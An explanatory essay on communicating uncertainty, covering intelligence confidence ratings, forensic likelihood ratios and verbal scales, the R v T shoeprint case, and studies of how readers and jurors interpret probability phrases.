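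Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars of cyber conflict, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. The tactical level concerns how the attackers got in and what their tools did. At the operational level, investigators reconstruct the attack as a whole and profile the attacker. The strategic level concerns who is responsible, why they did it, and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree and argue that the effort governments put into it depends on the political stakes.

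A single confidence level for a whole attribution hides differences in confidence between its parts. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that one group carried out a series of break-ins. If it did, they are 85% sure that it works for a certain government. If that is also true, they are 75% sure that the government ordered the break-ins. The chance that all three claims hold is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 61%. No comparable rule exists for combining two "high" ratings and a "moderate" one. A report that gives "high confidence" as its overall rating because most of its technical findings earned it may greatly overstate the case against the government.

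According to the Congressional Research Service, security companies have generally attributed attacks to groups that they track under code names, and left it to others to name governments. A "high confidence" rating from such a company therefore applies to its identification of the group, and doesn't cover a country that a journalist adds.

### Russian interference, 2016

In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security announced that the intelligence agencies were confident that the Russian government was behind the theft and publication of emails from the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the statement gave no evidence.

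The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a fuller assessment in January 2017. All three had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They also agreed that Putin and the Russian government had hoped to improve Donald Trump's chances, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA had moderate confidence.

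The agencies disagreed about a motive, which is a strategic-level question and cannot be established from server logs. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told senators a few months later that this judgment had fewer and weaker sources behind it than the others. The rating served its official purpose, because readers could see from it that one conclusion had a weaker basis than the others and that the agencies disagreed about whether this mattered.

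But the assessment did not include a probability for the motive. The NSA might have thought it 70% likely, or 95% likely based on one very good source. Some commentators treated the NSA's lower rating as partial dissent, although all three agencies agreed with the judgment, according to the text. Others ignored the rating. A sentence such as "we think this about 85% likely, mainly because of one source" would have made both mistakes harder to make.

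Later reviews of the ratings reached different conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2018 that the agencies had debated the difference openly and that both sides had reasonable arguments. In 2025 an internal CIA review, which Trump's CIA director John Ratcliffe had ordered, concluded that the judgment about motive had not deserved high confidence. Without an agreed test for "high", even people who have seen all the evidence will find the dispute hard to settle.

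### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies have attached confidence levels to opposing conclusions about the origin of COVID-19. In a summary ODNI published in August 2021, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged with low confidence that the virus had first reached humans through an infected animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that the first infection came from a laboratory-related incident. Others reached no conclusion. By early 2023 the Department of Energy, previously undecided, had come to favor the laboratory explanation with low confidence.

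In January 2025 the CIA, which had also been undecided, announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, though both remained plausible. The announcement combined a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, which the directive had forbidden ten years earlier.

After that change the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA favoured a research-related origin, while the Council and four agencies had last favoured a natural one. Low confidence makes a count of the agencies on each side nearly meaningless. An agency that thinks a research-related origin is 55% likely and one that thinks it is 45% likely could report opposite conclusions with low confidence, although they almost agree. Two agencies that favour the same origin could think it 55% and 90% likely. The agencies also drew on much of the same information,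 so each additional agency on a side adds less evidence than one with independent information would.

In March 2025 German newspapers reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory at 80–95%. The figure may be badly wrong, but it is much easier to compare with other estimates, or to argue with, than any of the American findings.

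### What confidence adds to a probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state both how likely a claim is and how confident they are in that judgment. They give four possible readings of the Iran estimate's claim that the country was "unlikely" to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013. The chance could be 10% or 40%, and in either case the analysts could have low confidence because they are speculating, or high confidence because they have reliable information. A government might want to respond differently to each.

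They favor keeping confidence ratings mainly because the ratings suggest how far new evidence might move an estimate. If analysts have little evidence for saying that a dictator has an even chance of falling, leaders might choose to wait for more.

The opposing view is that a well-stated probability already reflects the quality of the evidence, because a careful investigator gives a doubtful source a likelihood ratio close to 1. Two investigators who both arrive at 70% should therefore make the same bet, whatever their sources. This is correct for a decision that can't wait. If a registry must choose today whether to suspend an operator's account, only the probability of guilt and the harm from each possible mistake matter. Suppose suspending an innocent operator does 10 units of harm and leaving a guilty one active does 5. At a 70% probability of guilt, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3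 from suspending and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from doing nothing, so the registry should suspend.

The registry can't decide from a probability alone whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose the probability today is 70%, deciding now has an expected loss of 3 units, and waiting a day adds a loss of 1. If the company that runs the model will release logs tomorrow that settle the matter, the registry should wait, because it will then make the right choice and lose only 1. If no further evidence exists, waiting only raises the expected loss from 3 to 4. The probability today is 70% in both cases, because a 70% chance of rising to 100% and a 30% chance of falling to 0 still average 70%.

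A confidence rating can also convey how much a probability depends on one source. Two investigators might both start from prior odds of 1 to 4 and reach 70%. One relies on a single informant, with a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. The other has five independent clues with ratios of about 1.56 each, which multiply to about 9.3. If the informant is a fraud, the first investigator's figure falls from 70% to 20%. If one of the five clues is worthless, the second's falls only to 60%. Neither figure was wrong, because both investigators had already allowed for the risk of bad evidence, but a reader would want to know that the first could fall much further if one source failed.

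The arguments for a separate statement are therefore good, but they don't support the labels "low", "moderate" and "high". Friedman and Zeckhauser say that an analyst should be highly confident that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, and that high confidence implies that new information will change the estimate little. This is true of a fair coin before the toss, but an attribution concerns an event that has already happened, like a coin that has landed. An investigator's estimate may rest on excellent evidence even though one more log file could settle the question, and a single label can't express both facts.

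The labels have also worked poorly in practice. The Iran estimate defined confidence separately from probability and then used one for the other. Respondents in Kause and colleagues' study changed their probabilities when the confidence level changed. In the Pentagon's 1976 trial, readers liked the percentages and saw little use for the letters that graded the sources. None of the people involved had trouble with the idea that some estimates rest on weaker evidence than others. An investigator can convey how well supported an estimate is in a sentence, such as "about 70%, but 20% if the informant is lying, and the provider's logs would settle it."

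## Scales for the strength of evidence

The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) comes from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which links more than sixty laboratories. Under its method, laboratories grade only the evidence and leave the prior odds to the court. Biedermann's *Guidance documents for evaluative reporting in forensic science* traces this method to a 2009 standard from an association of British and Irish laboratories.

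A forensic examiner who analyses glass fragments knows little about the rest of the case. In a trial, the prior odds come from witnesses, alibis and motives. In *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales tells experts that they should not see information irrelevant to their task, such as a suspect's previous convictions. An examiner who gave a probability of guilt would therefore have to guess the prior odds. If the guess drew on a witness's description of a burglar, jurors who had heard the same witness would count that evidence twice.

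### An evaluative report, step by step

*ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers by Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), works through a simplified version of a real burglary. Someone smashed the front window of a mobile phone shop with a hammer, leaving behind the hammer and a large bloodstain on the window frame. The police arrested Mr S the same night and sent his clothes to the laboratory. Mr S denied any involvement, saying that he had been in a fight at the local pub, had a nosebleed and broken a couple of bottles, and that he must have run into the real burglar.

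The examiner needs the defence's account because a likelihood ratio compares two propositions, and the defence usually supplies one of them. For the glass on the clothes, the propositions were that Mr S broke the window and that he had nothing to do with the burglary. ENFSI's rules bar an examiner who has only the prosecution's account from weighing the findings. Fragments "consistent with" the window might be just as consistent with something else. When a suspect says nothing, the examiner may adopt a reasonable alternative on the suspect's behalf, but the report must state it. ENFSI warns that the proposition "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest possible ratio, and tells examiners to choose propositions for their relevance instead.

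Before looking at the clothes, the examiner writes down the possible findings and how probable each is under each proposition. In this table, only the ratio of 2,000 comes from Champod and colleagues. The other figures are invented to show the method.

| Possible finding | If Mr S broke the window | If he had nothing to do with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching glass | 5% | 97% | about 1/19 |
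| One or two matching fragments | 15% | 2.96% | about 5 |
| Many matching fragments | 80% | 0.04% | 2,000 |

Finding no glass would also be evidence, since it is about 19 times more probable if Mr S was not involved than if he was. The examiner fills in the table before seeing the results because people tend to adjust their expectations to fit results. Someone who has just found two fragments can easily decide that a window-breaker would carry about two.

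The examiner then searches the clothes, reads off the ratio, and records the reasons for any change to the estimates, such as the glass turning out to be a rare type. The examiner chooses the words last. In the primer's case, the report says that the glass provides "strong support" for the proposition that Mr S broke the window rather than that he had nothing to do with it, and explains that the findings are about 2,000 times more probable if he broke it. ENFSI requires the report to name the propositions and the case information behind them, and to warn that the conclusion may change if that information does.

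### The words and their ranges

ENFSI offers its verbal scale as an illustration, and laboratories may choose other terms. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (2016), Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues describe the scale their Lausanne laboratory adopted. The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for Forensic Autosomal DNA Examinations* (2022) prescribes a scale for federal DNA examiners, and the Forensic Science Regulator has another for conclusions that rest on limited data.

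| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support is | Lausanne: support is | US Justice Department: support is | England and Wales: findings are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak | Weak or limited | Limited | No more probable (up to about 3), then slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
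| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Extremely strong | Strong | – |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Extremely strong | Very strong | – |

The glass on Mr S's clothes, with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, is "strong" support on ENFSI's scale, "very strong" in Lausanne and "moderate" in an American federal laboratory. The American scale is for DNA, where ratios in the billions are common, so its stronger terms start at higher ratios. Scales can also use the same phrase for different ranges. ENFSI allows examiners to write "much more probable" instead of "strong support" for ratios of 1,000 to 10,000, while the British regulator uses "much more probable" for 100 to 1,000.

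The Department of Justice forbids examiners to use a verbal rating without the likelihood ratio, and requires any report that uses a rating to print the whole scale. ENFSI asks for at least an indication of the ratio's order of magnitude, and insists that examiners work out the ratio before choosing the rating.

SWGDAM (2025), a working group of DNA specialists that advises the FBI, explains the American boundaries partly by how often an innocent person would score that high. A ratio of 100 means that the result is 100 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. The probabilities of all results with a ratio of at least 100 add up to at most 1 if the DNA is there, so they add up to at most 1 in 100 if it isn't. At most one unrelated person in a hundred would therefore get a ratio of 100 or more by chance, and at most one in a million would reach "very strong".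 This assumes that the probabilities behind the ratio are right and that nobody mixed up the samples.

The bottom of the scale causes more trouble than the top. Readers sometimes take "weak support" for one proposition as support for its rival, so ENFSI tells examiners to add an explanation where this could happen, and SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited". The British regulator goes further and treats likelihood ratios up to about 3 as no help in deciding between the propositions. SWGDAM rejects treating any such range as uninformative, and the arithmetic supports its position. A ratio of 3 moves even odds to a probability of 75%, and three independent findings with that ratio multiply to 27. The regulator's rule is easier to defend where the ratio is a rough estimate, because an examiner working from limited data may be unable to tell 3 from 1.

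### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists arrange the propositions in a case in a hierarchy, according to the question each one concerns. A *source* proposition is about where a trace came from, for instance that the blood on the window frame is Mr S's. An *activity* proposition is about what someone did, such as breaking the window. An *offence* proposition is that someone committed a crime. DNA examiners add a *sub-source* level for cases where they can match a profile but can't tell whether it came from blood, skin or something else.

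A finding can be strong evidence at one level and weak evidence at the next. In the burglary, the bloodstain's DNA profile was more than a billion times more probable if Mr S left it than if an unrelated stranger did. The DNA on the hammer's handle also matched Mr S, but the dispute was about how it got there, since a burglar who had brushed against him could have carried traces of it on a glove. The examiner's ratio for Mr S having handled the hammer was about 400.

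ENFSI describes a more extreme case, in which a suspect accused of a sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a source-level ratio in the billions doesn't help decide between the two accounts, and jurors could take it as proof of the assault. If this much DNA would be present in 60% of cases after the alleged act and 20% after the contact he describes, the ratio that matters is 3. ENFSI does not let an examiner who lacks the data for those two percentages fall back on the source question just because it is easier to answer.

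Moving down a level can also hide evidence that favours the suspect. In another of ENFSI's examples, someone has kicked in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects to find many fragments from both sheets on the culprit's clothes. The suspect's clothes have only two fragments, both matching the same sheet. If asked only whether those two came from the window, an examiner might report support for the prosecution. To assess whether the suspect kicked it in, the examiner also has to account for the expected fragments that weren't found, and the answer may favour the defence.

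The main issue in Barry George's appeal against his conviction for the murder of the television presenter Jill Dando was a single particle of gunshot residue found in his pocket. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not George had fired the gun. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so the particle should not have counted against him.

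The court decides questions at the offence level. The Forensic Science Regulator says, for example, that a medical expert may describe a wound but may not conclude that it amounts to "wounding", a term with a legal definition.

The same levels apply to the RubyGems uploads. "A language model wrote this code" is a source proposition. Even overwhelming evidence for it does not show whether an AI agent uploaded the package or a person pasted in the code and uploaded the package manually.

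### The transposed conditional

Reading "the evidence is 100 times more probable if X is true" as "X is 100 times more probable than its rival" is a mistake that forensic scientists call transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose a burglar left a shoeprint. The suspect's shoe would certainly leave a print like it, and so would one in a hundred other shoes, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Suppose also that the burglar could be any of 2,001 people, including the suspect, and that nothing else distinguishes them. About 20 of the other 2,000 have shoes that would leave such a print. The suspect is one of about 21 people who fit, so the probability that the suspect left the print is about 5%. Someone who transposes the conditional would take the odds to be 100 to 1, a probability of 99%.

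Champod and colleagues list sentences that the burglary examiner must not write however large the ratio, such as "It is very likely that Mr S touched the hammer". In a paragraph supplied for experts' reports, the Forensic Science Regulator explains that the level of support does not by itself make one proposition more likely than the other.

Marquis and colleagues suggest showing the court how the likelihood ratio changes different starting probabilities. In their example, an examiner compares a disputed signature with Mr Jones's and finds the results 10 times more probable if a stranger signed than if Mr Jones did. A court that had put the probability of a stranger at 10% should raise it to about 53%, one that began at 50% should raise it to 91%, and one that began at 90% should raise it to 99%. The examiner can report all three without choosing between them. This is probably the best safeguard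 proposed so far, because it shows the effect of the court's starting probability instead of only warning that the ratio leaves it out.

### *R v T*

English judges considered the method in *T, Regina v* (2010), usually called *R v T*. A jury had convicted T of murder partly on shoeprint evidence. The expert reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's Nike trainers had made the marks, but did not disclose the calculation behind the phrase.

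The expert had multiplied four ratios. One in five shoes that the Forensic Science Service had examined had the same sole pattern, so the pattern scored 5. About half of such shoes would show similar wear, so wear scored 2. Damage scored 1, and size must have scored about 10, because the total was roughly 100. The Open University says in its teaching material on the case that the damage score was wrong. The prints showed damage that T's trainers did not have, which should have counted in T's favour, with a ratio below 1.

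Under cross-examination, the expert gave national sales figures instead. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole, about 3% of them in T's size, while about 300 million pairs of sports shoes had been sold in Britain in seven years. If we ignore the different periods the two figures cover, they imply that about one pair in 12,700 had that sole in T's size. The laboratory's data gave one in 50 for the same pattern and size. With the wear included, the jurors could have arrived at a ratio of about 25,000, whereas the expert's was 100.

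The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. It objected to the hidden calculation and held that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and perhaps other fields with a "firm statistical base". The laboratory's database held 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain buy about 42 million a year. The court thought it more precise to say that T's shoes "could have made" the marks. An expert who went further had to present the opinion as subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

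Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement defending the method, and Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011) expanded on it in *Evidence evaluation*. Redmayne and colleagues agreed with the court that the expert should have shown the calculation. They rejected most of the rest of the judgment, and their argument is stronger. "Could have made" is true of every shoe with that sole, and a juror who hears it from an expert may well take it to mean "probably made". The size of the database was also not a problem. A random sample of 8,122 would estimate a share of 20% to within about one percentage point, whether people buy a million shoes a year or 42 million.

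The sample needs to represent the right people. The laboratory's shoes came from suspects, whose taste in trainers was probably closer to that of burglars and murderers than the general public's is. Redmayne and colleagues also note that the court transposed the conditional in its judgment, though it had condemned that error in earlier cases.

The likelihood ratio also has critics outside the courts. The Forensic Institute complains in *Guides on Expert Evidence for judges* that courts and experts around the world keep misunderstanding it, while some experts insist that it is the only way to assess evidence. That is a fair complaint about communication, but the phrase "could have made" conveys even less about the strength of the evidence.

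Less than five months after that ruling, the same court softened its position in *R v South*, accepting a shoeprint expert's verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) interprets the decision as also letting experts give the probability that a particular shoe made the mark, provided they present it as a personal judgment based on experience rather than data. On this reading, English experts could make a statement that ENFSI forbids.

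### Numbers from thin data

*R v T* left open what an examiner should do when no good database exists, which is the usual situation outside DNA. ENFSI recommends using published data where possible, then unpublished data, then experience the examiner can document. Whatever the basis, the examiner must express each probability as a number, not a word like "rare". ENFSI also recommends trying other plausible values to see how much the ratio changes. If the 0.04% in the glass table could as easily be 0.2%, the ratio falls from 2,000 to 400, and "strong" becomes "moderately strong".

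Small data sets also limit how large a ratio an examiner can justify. Suppose an examiner has checked the clothes of 200 uninvolved people and found such glass on none of them. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the usual 95% limit of three divided by the sample size. If the chance of finding the glass on someone who was involved is 80%, the survey supports a ratio of only about 50. Justifying a rate of 0.04% this way would take a survey of about 7,500 people. The Forensic Science Regulator doubts that a single observation could justify a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality data set.

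The regulator's 2026 guidance is closer to the judges' position than ENFSI's guidance is. When the data are good, the expert gives the likelihood ratio to at most two significant figures. When the data are limited, the expert gives its order of magnitude and a phrase from the scale. An expert relying on experience alone gives only the phrase, with a warning that other experts may disagree, and nobody may infer a ratio from it.

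Leaving out numbers protects jurors from false precision, but it makes the phrase's meaning unclear. An expert who chooses "much more probable" over "more probable" has judged how much more probable, and jurors can't use that judgment without some idea of the size. Redmayne and colleagues had warned that, without numbers behind the words, one cautious expert's "moderate support" would equal another's "very strong support". A wide range, such as "somewhere between 20 and 500", would express the expert's uncertainty more honestly.

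### What the Lausanne laboratory found

Marquis and colleagues wrote up the discussions they held while introducing their scale, and some of the problems they describe came from the wording. "Weak" makes a finding sound useless, though a ratio of 10 can settle a case that is already nearly decided. "Extremely strong" is the highest label, so it has to cover ratios of both 10,000 and a billion.

People would call a likelihood ratio of 1,000 strong for glass evidence but unimpressive for DNA, although it shifts the odds by the same factor in both cases. They also treated the ratio as a fixed property of the evidence, when changing the propositions being compared can alter it completely.

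The laboratory decided not to print the full scale in its reports. Readers who see it tend to judge a finding by its position on the scale and to feel that a low position is a poor result, when what matters is how much the finding changes the odds in their own case. The Americans require the full scale on the grounds that a single word has no context without it. Both concerns are reasonable, but readers don't need the full scale if the report gives the number.

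For weak findings, the laboratory states in one sentence which proposition the results support and in another that the support is limited. When a likelihood ratio is below 1, examiners swap the propositions, because "10 times more probable if a stranger signed" is easier to follow than "0.1 times as probable if Mr Jones signed". They also recommend a note explaining what the results do not mean, partly because translators, like lawyers, can transpose the conditional.

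Whatever words a verbal scale uses, it can't give the combined strength of several findings precisely. Suppose one finding gives "moderately strong" support on ENFSI's scale and another, independent of it and addressing the same two propositions, gives "strong" support. Together they multiply the odds by between 100,000 and 10 million, and the range can't be narrowed from the verbal ratings alone. Marquis and colleagues would drop the words entirely if examiners could state their numbers coherently and courts could use those numbers.

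## What readers take the words to mean

When an investigator uses "likely" as an official table defines it, readers learn the intended probability only if they understand the word the same way. Psychologists usually test readers' understanding by showing them sentences from real reports and asking what probability the writer had in mind. Much of this work has used the IPCC's terms for likelihood.

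### Climate sentences

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study of 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences about the climate, nearly all containing "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed to fit. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click a button to open the IPCC's table. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

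The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. When the sentence gave no numbers, 53% of all best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 41% when it did. The results were worst for "very unlikely", which officially means a chance below 10%. Its median estimate was 33% without numbers, the same as for "unlikely", and still 17% with them.

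Some of this trouble probably came from the sentences. To balance the design, the researchers had swapped negative words into four of them, which left three with a double negative. In one, heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the second negative would have given a high number where the researchers expected a low one.

The largest study, described in Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, surveyed 25 samples in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, which is odds of a little over 2 to 1. The IPCC uses the phrase to mean odds of at least 9 to 1.

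Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale and compared their results with two of the climate studies. The figures below are the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| Readers | Scale | No guide | Table available | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national survey (2012) | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
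| 25 samples, 17 languages (2014) | IPCC | – | 27% | 40% |
| 924 volunteers, mostly Australian (2019) | US (ICD 203) | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The four IPCC ranges cover about 22% of the probability scale on average, so random answers would fall within them about 22% of the time. American readers without a guide did no better. Their answers leaned steadily towards the middle of the scale, outside the IPCC's ranges for these words, so they weren't simply guessing. Their average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", only ten points apart.

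Making the table available had almost no effect, largely because few people looked at it. In the multi-country study, participants clicked its link about one time in eight.

The way the IPCC writes its ranges may add to the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people read "66–100%" less cautiously than "> 66%", though the two mean the same thing. Readers of "> 66%" may well take the probability to be 66%.

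Another remedy is to fit the table to its readers. Ho and colleagues took the numbers that Americans gave for the four words on their own and set each boundary where one word gave way to the next. When they tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers, at least 40% of the readers' estimates fell inside them. Only 25–27% fell inside the IPCC's ranges, even though these readers had access to the IPCC's table.

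Part of that gain comes from making the ranges wider. In one of the new lists, "very likely" starts at 75%, so its range is 25 points wide instead of 10. "Likely" covers 40–75%, so an author could call a claim likely while thinking it probably false. Budescu still recommended in 2016 that the IPCC change its ranges to match ordinary usage, but the panel kept its old ones. I think the panel was right at least about "likely", because a word that covers probabilities both above and below 50% is not much use, even if readers understand it perfectly.

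### Intelligence sentences

Wintle and colleagues showed 924 volunteers eight statements from published US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group got no guide to the probability terms, a second got a link to ODNI's table, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

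Besides counting best estimates, the researchers measured how much each reader's whole range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with no guide, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half the people offered the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that the overlap score penalised readers for being precise. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that whole range lies within ODNI's 55–80%. They reanalysed the data, scoring how much of the reader's range lay inside the official one. Agreement rose to 51% with no guide, 60% with the table and 82% with brackets. Their measure is fairer, but both measures rank the formats the same way, so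 the case for printed numbers doesn't depend on which one is used.

These readers did much better than the climate readers, but the comparison makes the American scale look slightly better than it is. ODNI's "very likely" starts at 80% and the IPCC's at 90%, so a reader who takes the phrase to mean 85% is right on ODNI's scale and wrong on the IPCC's. The subject also matters. In the climate studies, readings varied with people's views on climate change, whereas Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' politics and their best estimates.

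Even readers whose estimates fall within the official range can be misled about a particular case. When the volunteers read "likely" in context, their average best estimate was 73%, near the top of ODNI's range. An analyst who believes there is a 56% chance that an AI agent made an upload may correctly write "likely", but the typical reader will take the odds to be about 2.7 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1.

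Analysts themselves don't use the words as their agencies define them. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts on a training course to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. They built ranges from the answers and tested them on 27 British analysts, who understood these ranges better than the official American or British ones. They concluded that analysts' conceptions "simply do not match those of the organizational lexicons". Both samples were small, however, and Wintle and colleagues cite earlier work by Mandel that found fairly good agreement between readers and a Canadian intelligence unit's nine-step scale.

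There is some interest in replacing the words with pictures. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, 2025) presented probabilities to analysts as words, line thickness and shades of darkness. The analysts were more sensitive to probability when it was expressed in words than in line thickness, but words had no such advantage over darkness. Shading is hard to quote in a news story, so the result is mostly useful for charts and maps.

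### Jurors and "weak support"

Forensic phrases are harder for jurors to use than probability words, because a juror must first understand how strong the evidence is and then combine it with the rest of the evidence in the case. *Perception problems of the verbal scale* (2014) tested the first step by asking 400 volunteers to read excerpts from mock expert statements and indicate how strong each phrase from the scale seemed. The study, which its abstract calls preliminary, reports "serious misunderstandings" and concludes that lay people are unlikely to understand the terms properly.

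The psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues found a more specific failure, which they called the weak evidence effect. They asked mock jurors how likely a defendant was to be guilty, before and after hearing the forensic evidence. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers, jurors who heard that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Those who heard the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support for guilt, thought the defendant *less* likely to be guilty.

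In a follow-up experiment, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, report that 64% of participants showed the effect when they heard only the words, and 13% when they heard the number. Printing the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges reduced the 64% to 32%. This counts against the Lausanne laboratory's decision to leave the scale out of its reports, though the effect was less common still with the number alone.

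The experiments don't show whether "limited" is safer than "weak", because Martire's jurors heard both words together. SWGDAM was making a reasonable guess when it replaced "weak" with "limited". Both words might fail because jurors expect the prosecution to bring its best evidence, and may conclude from a weak finding that there is nothing better.

### How far the evidence moves people

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which researchers presented numerical likelihood ratios to lay people, often alongside other formats. Many of the experiments can be scored by an *effective likelihood ratio*, a person's odds after hearing the evidence divided by their odds before. If someone's odds move from 1:4 to 1:1, their effective ratio is 4, whatever the expert said.

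The effective ratios were nearly always far too small. A stated ratio of a million often produced a median effective ratio below ten. This happened with words, numbers and random-match probabilities ("one person in a million would match"), and no format did consistently better.

The experiments exaggerate the failure somewhat, because several asked for answers in whole percentages. A person who began at 50% and ended at 99%, the highest answer short of certainty, had an effective ratio of only 99. But people also fell well short when they could give any odds.

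They may also have had good reasons to discount what they heard. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 1% chance that a laboratory would report a match by mistake, for instance after swapping two samples. A match is then at most about 100 times more probable if the suspect left the trace than if a stranger did, however rare the DNA profile is. In Thompson and Newman (2015), *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, people gave less weight to shoeprints than to DNA with the same stated ratio, as one would expect if they doubted that shoeprints can be so conclusive. Expecting occasional laboratory errors can explain an effective ratio of 100. For an effective ratio below ten, a juror would have to expect false matches more than 10% of the time, and I doubt that most people distrust laboratories that much.

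People notice differences in strength, up to a point. Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers' responses may change in a single step, somewhere between ratios of 100 and 450. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect that was about the same for all three. Few studies have tried more than two values, so this is still a hypothesis. If it's right, readers divide evidence into "some" and "a lot" and ignore the finer distinctions between the six or seven grades on the official scales.

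Large numbers can also confuse people. Thompson, Grady and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived strength of forensic scientists' reporting statements about source conclusions*, asked lay people which of two statements was stronger evidence that two items had a common source. When the statements gave random-match probabilities, 18% wrongly picked "1 in 100,000" over "1 in 10 million".

### An explanation on video

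In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested whether people misuse likelihood ratios because nobody has told them what the ratios mean. Participants watched videoed expert testimony about a voice recording. The expert reported a ratio of either 30 or 3,000, and for some participants also explained what a likelihood ratio is. Participants gave their odds before and after.

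The researchers excluded people from the results when it was unclear from their answers whether they had applied Bayes' rule correctly or transposed the conditional. For example, a person who starts at even odds and ends at 30 to 1 after hearing a likelihood ratio of 30 may have done either, because both give the same answer.

| | Explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 232 | 272 |
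| Used the stated ratio correctly | 7 (3%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Gave the ratio as their final odds | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

The explanation may have helped slightly, but the researchers did not find the evidence convincing. "Correctly" is also a strict standard, since a viewer who halved the ratio to allow for laboratory mistakes counts as wrong. Participants who thought the expert more trustworthy or better qualified tended to use larger effective ratios.

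There is little evidence on whether a chart helps readers avoid the transposed conditional, and so far it shows no benefit. In an older experiment by Nance and Morris, some people from a jury pool received a chart converting each starting probability into a final one, much like the examples that Marquis and colleagues recommend. About 9% of them gave an answer that looked like the transposed conditional, compared with 8% of those who heard only the ratio. The chart still shows readers how the calculation runs from a starting probability to a final one.

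People make that mistake less often than lawyers fear when they give their own odds, but it is much more common when they judge someone else's statement. Thompson and Newman asked people whether statements containing the fallacy were correct. Among those who had seen a numerical likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one, compared with 26% of those who had seen a phrase such as "extremely strong support". In a later study by Bali and colleagues, the figures were 93% and 84%. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people accepted wording that resembled what they had just read, without looking closely. If so, the figures are a poor measure of what jurors believe, but a fairly good warning that readers may accept a journalist's mistaken paraphrase of an expert.

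### The phrases nobody tested

Morrison and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verbal statement. One grades the strength of support, as in "The findings provide strong support for the proposition that Mr S broke the window." The other expresses a likelihood ratio in words, as in "The findings are much more probable if Mr S broke the window than if he did not." None of the studies they reviewed had tested people's understanding of the second kind.

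This is compatible with the bad results for "weak support", which all concern the first kind. The Forensic Science Regulator's phrases, such as "slightly more probable", are of the second kind, so the review offers no evidence about whether jurors understand them. The review covered only studies that presented numerical likelihood ratios. That criterion excluded the study of 400 volunteers, which is not among the 17, and may have excluded other tests of words.

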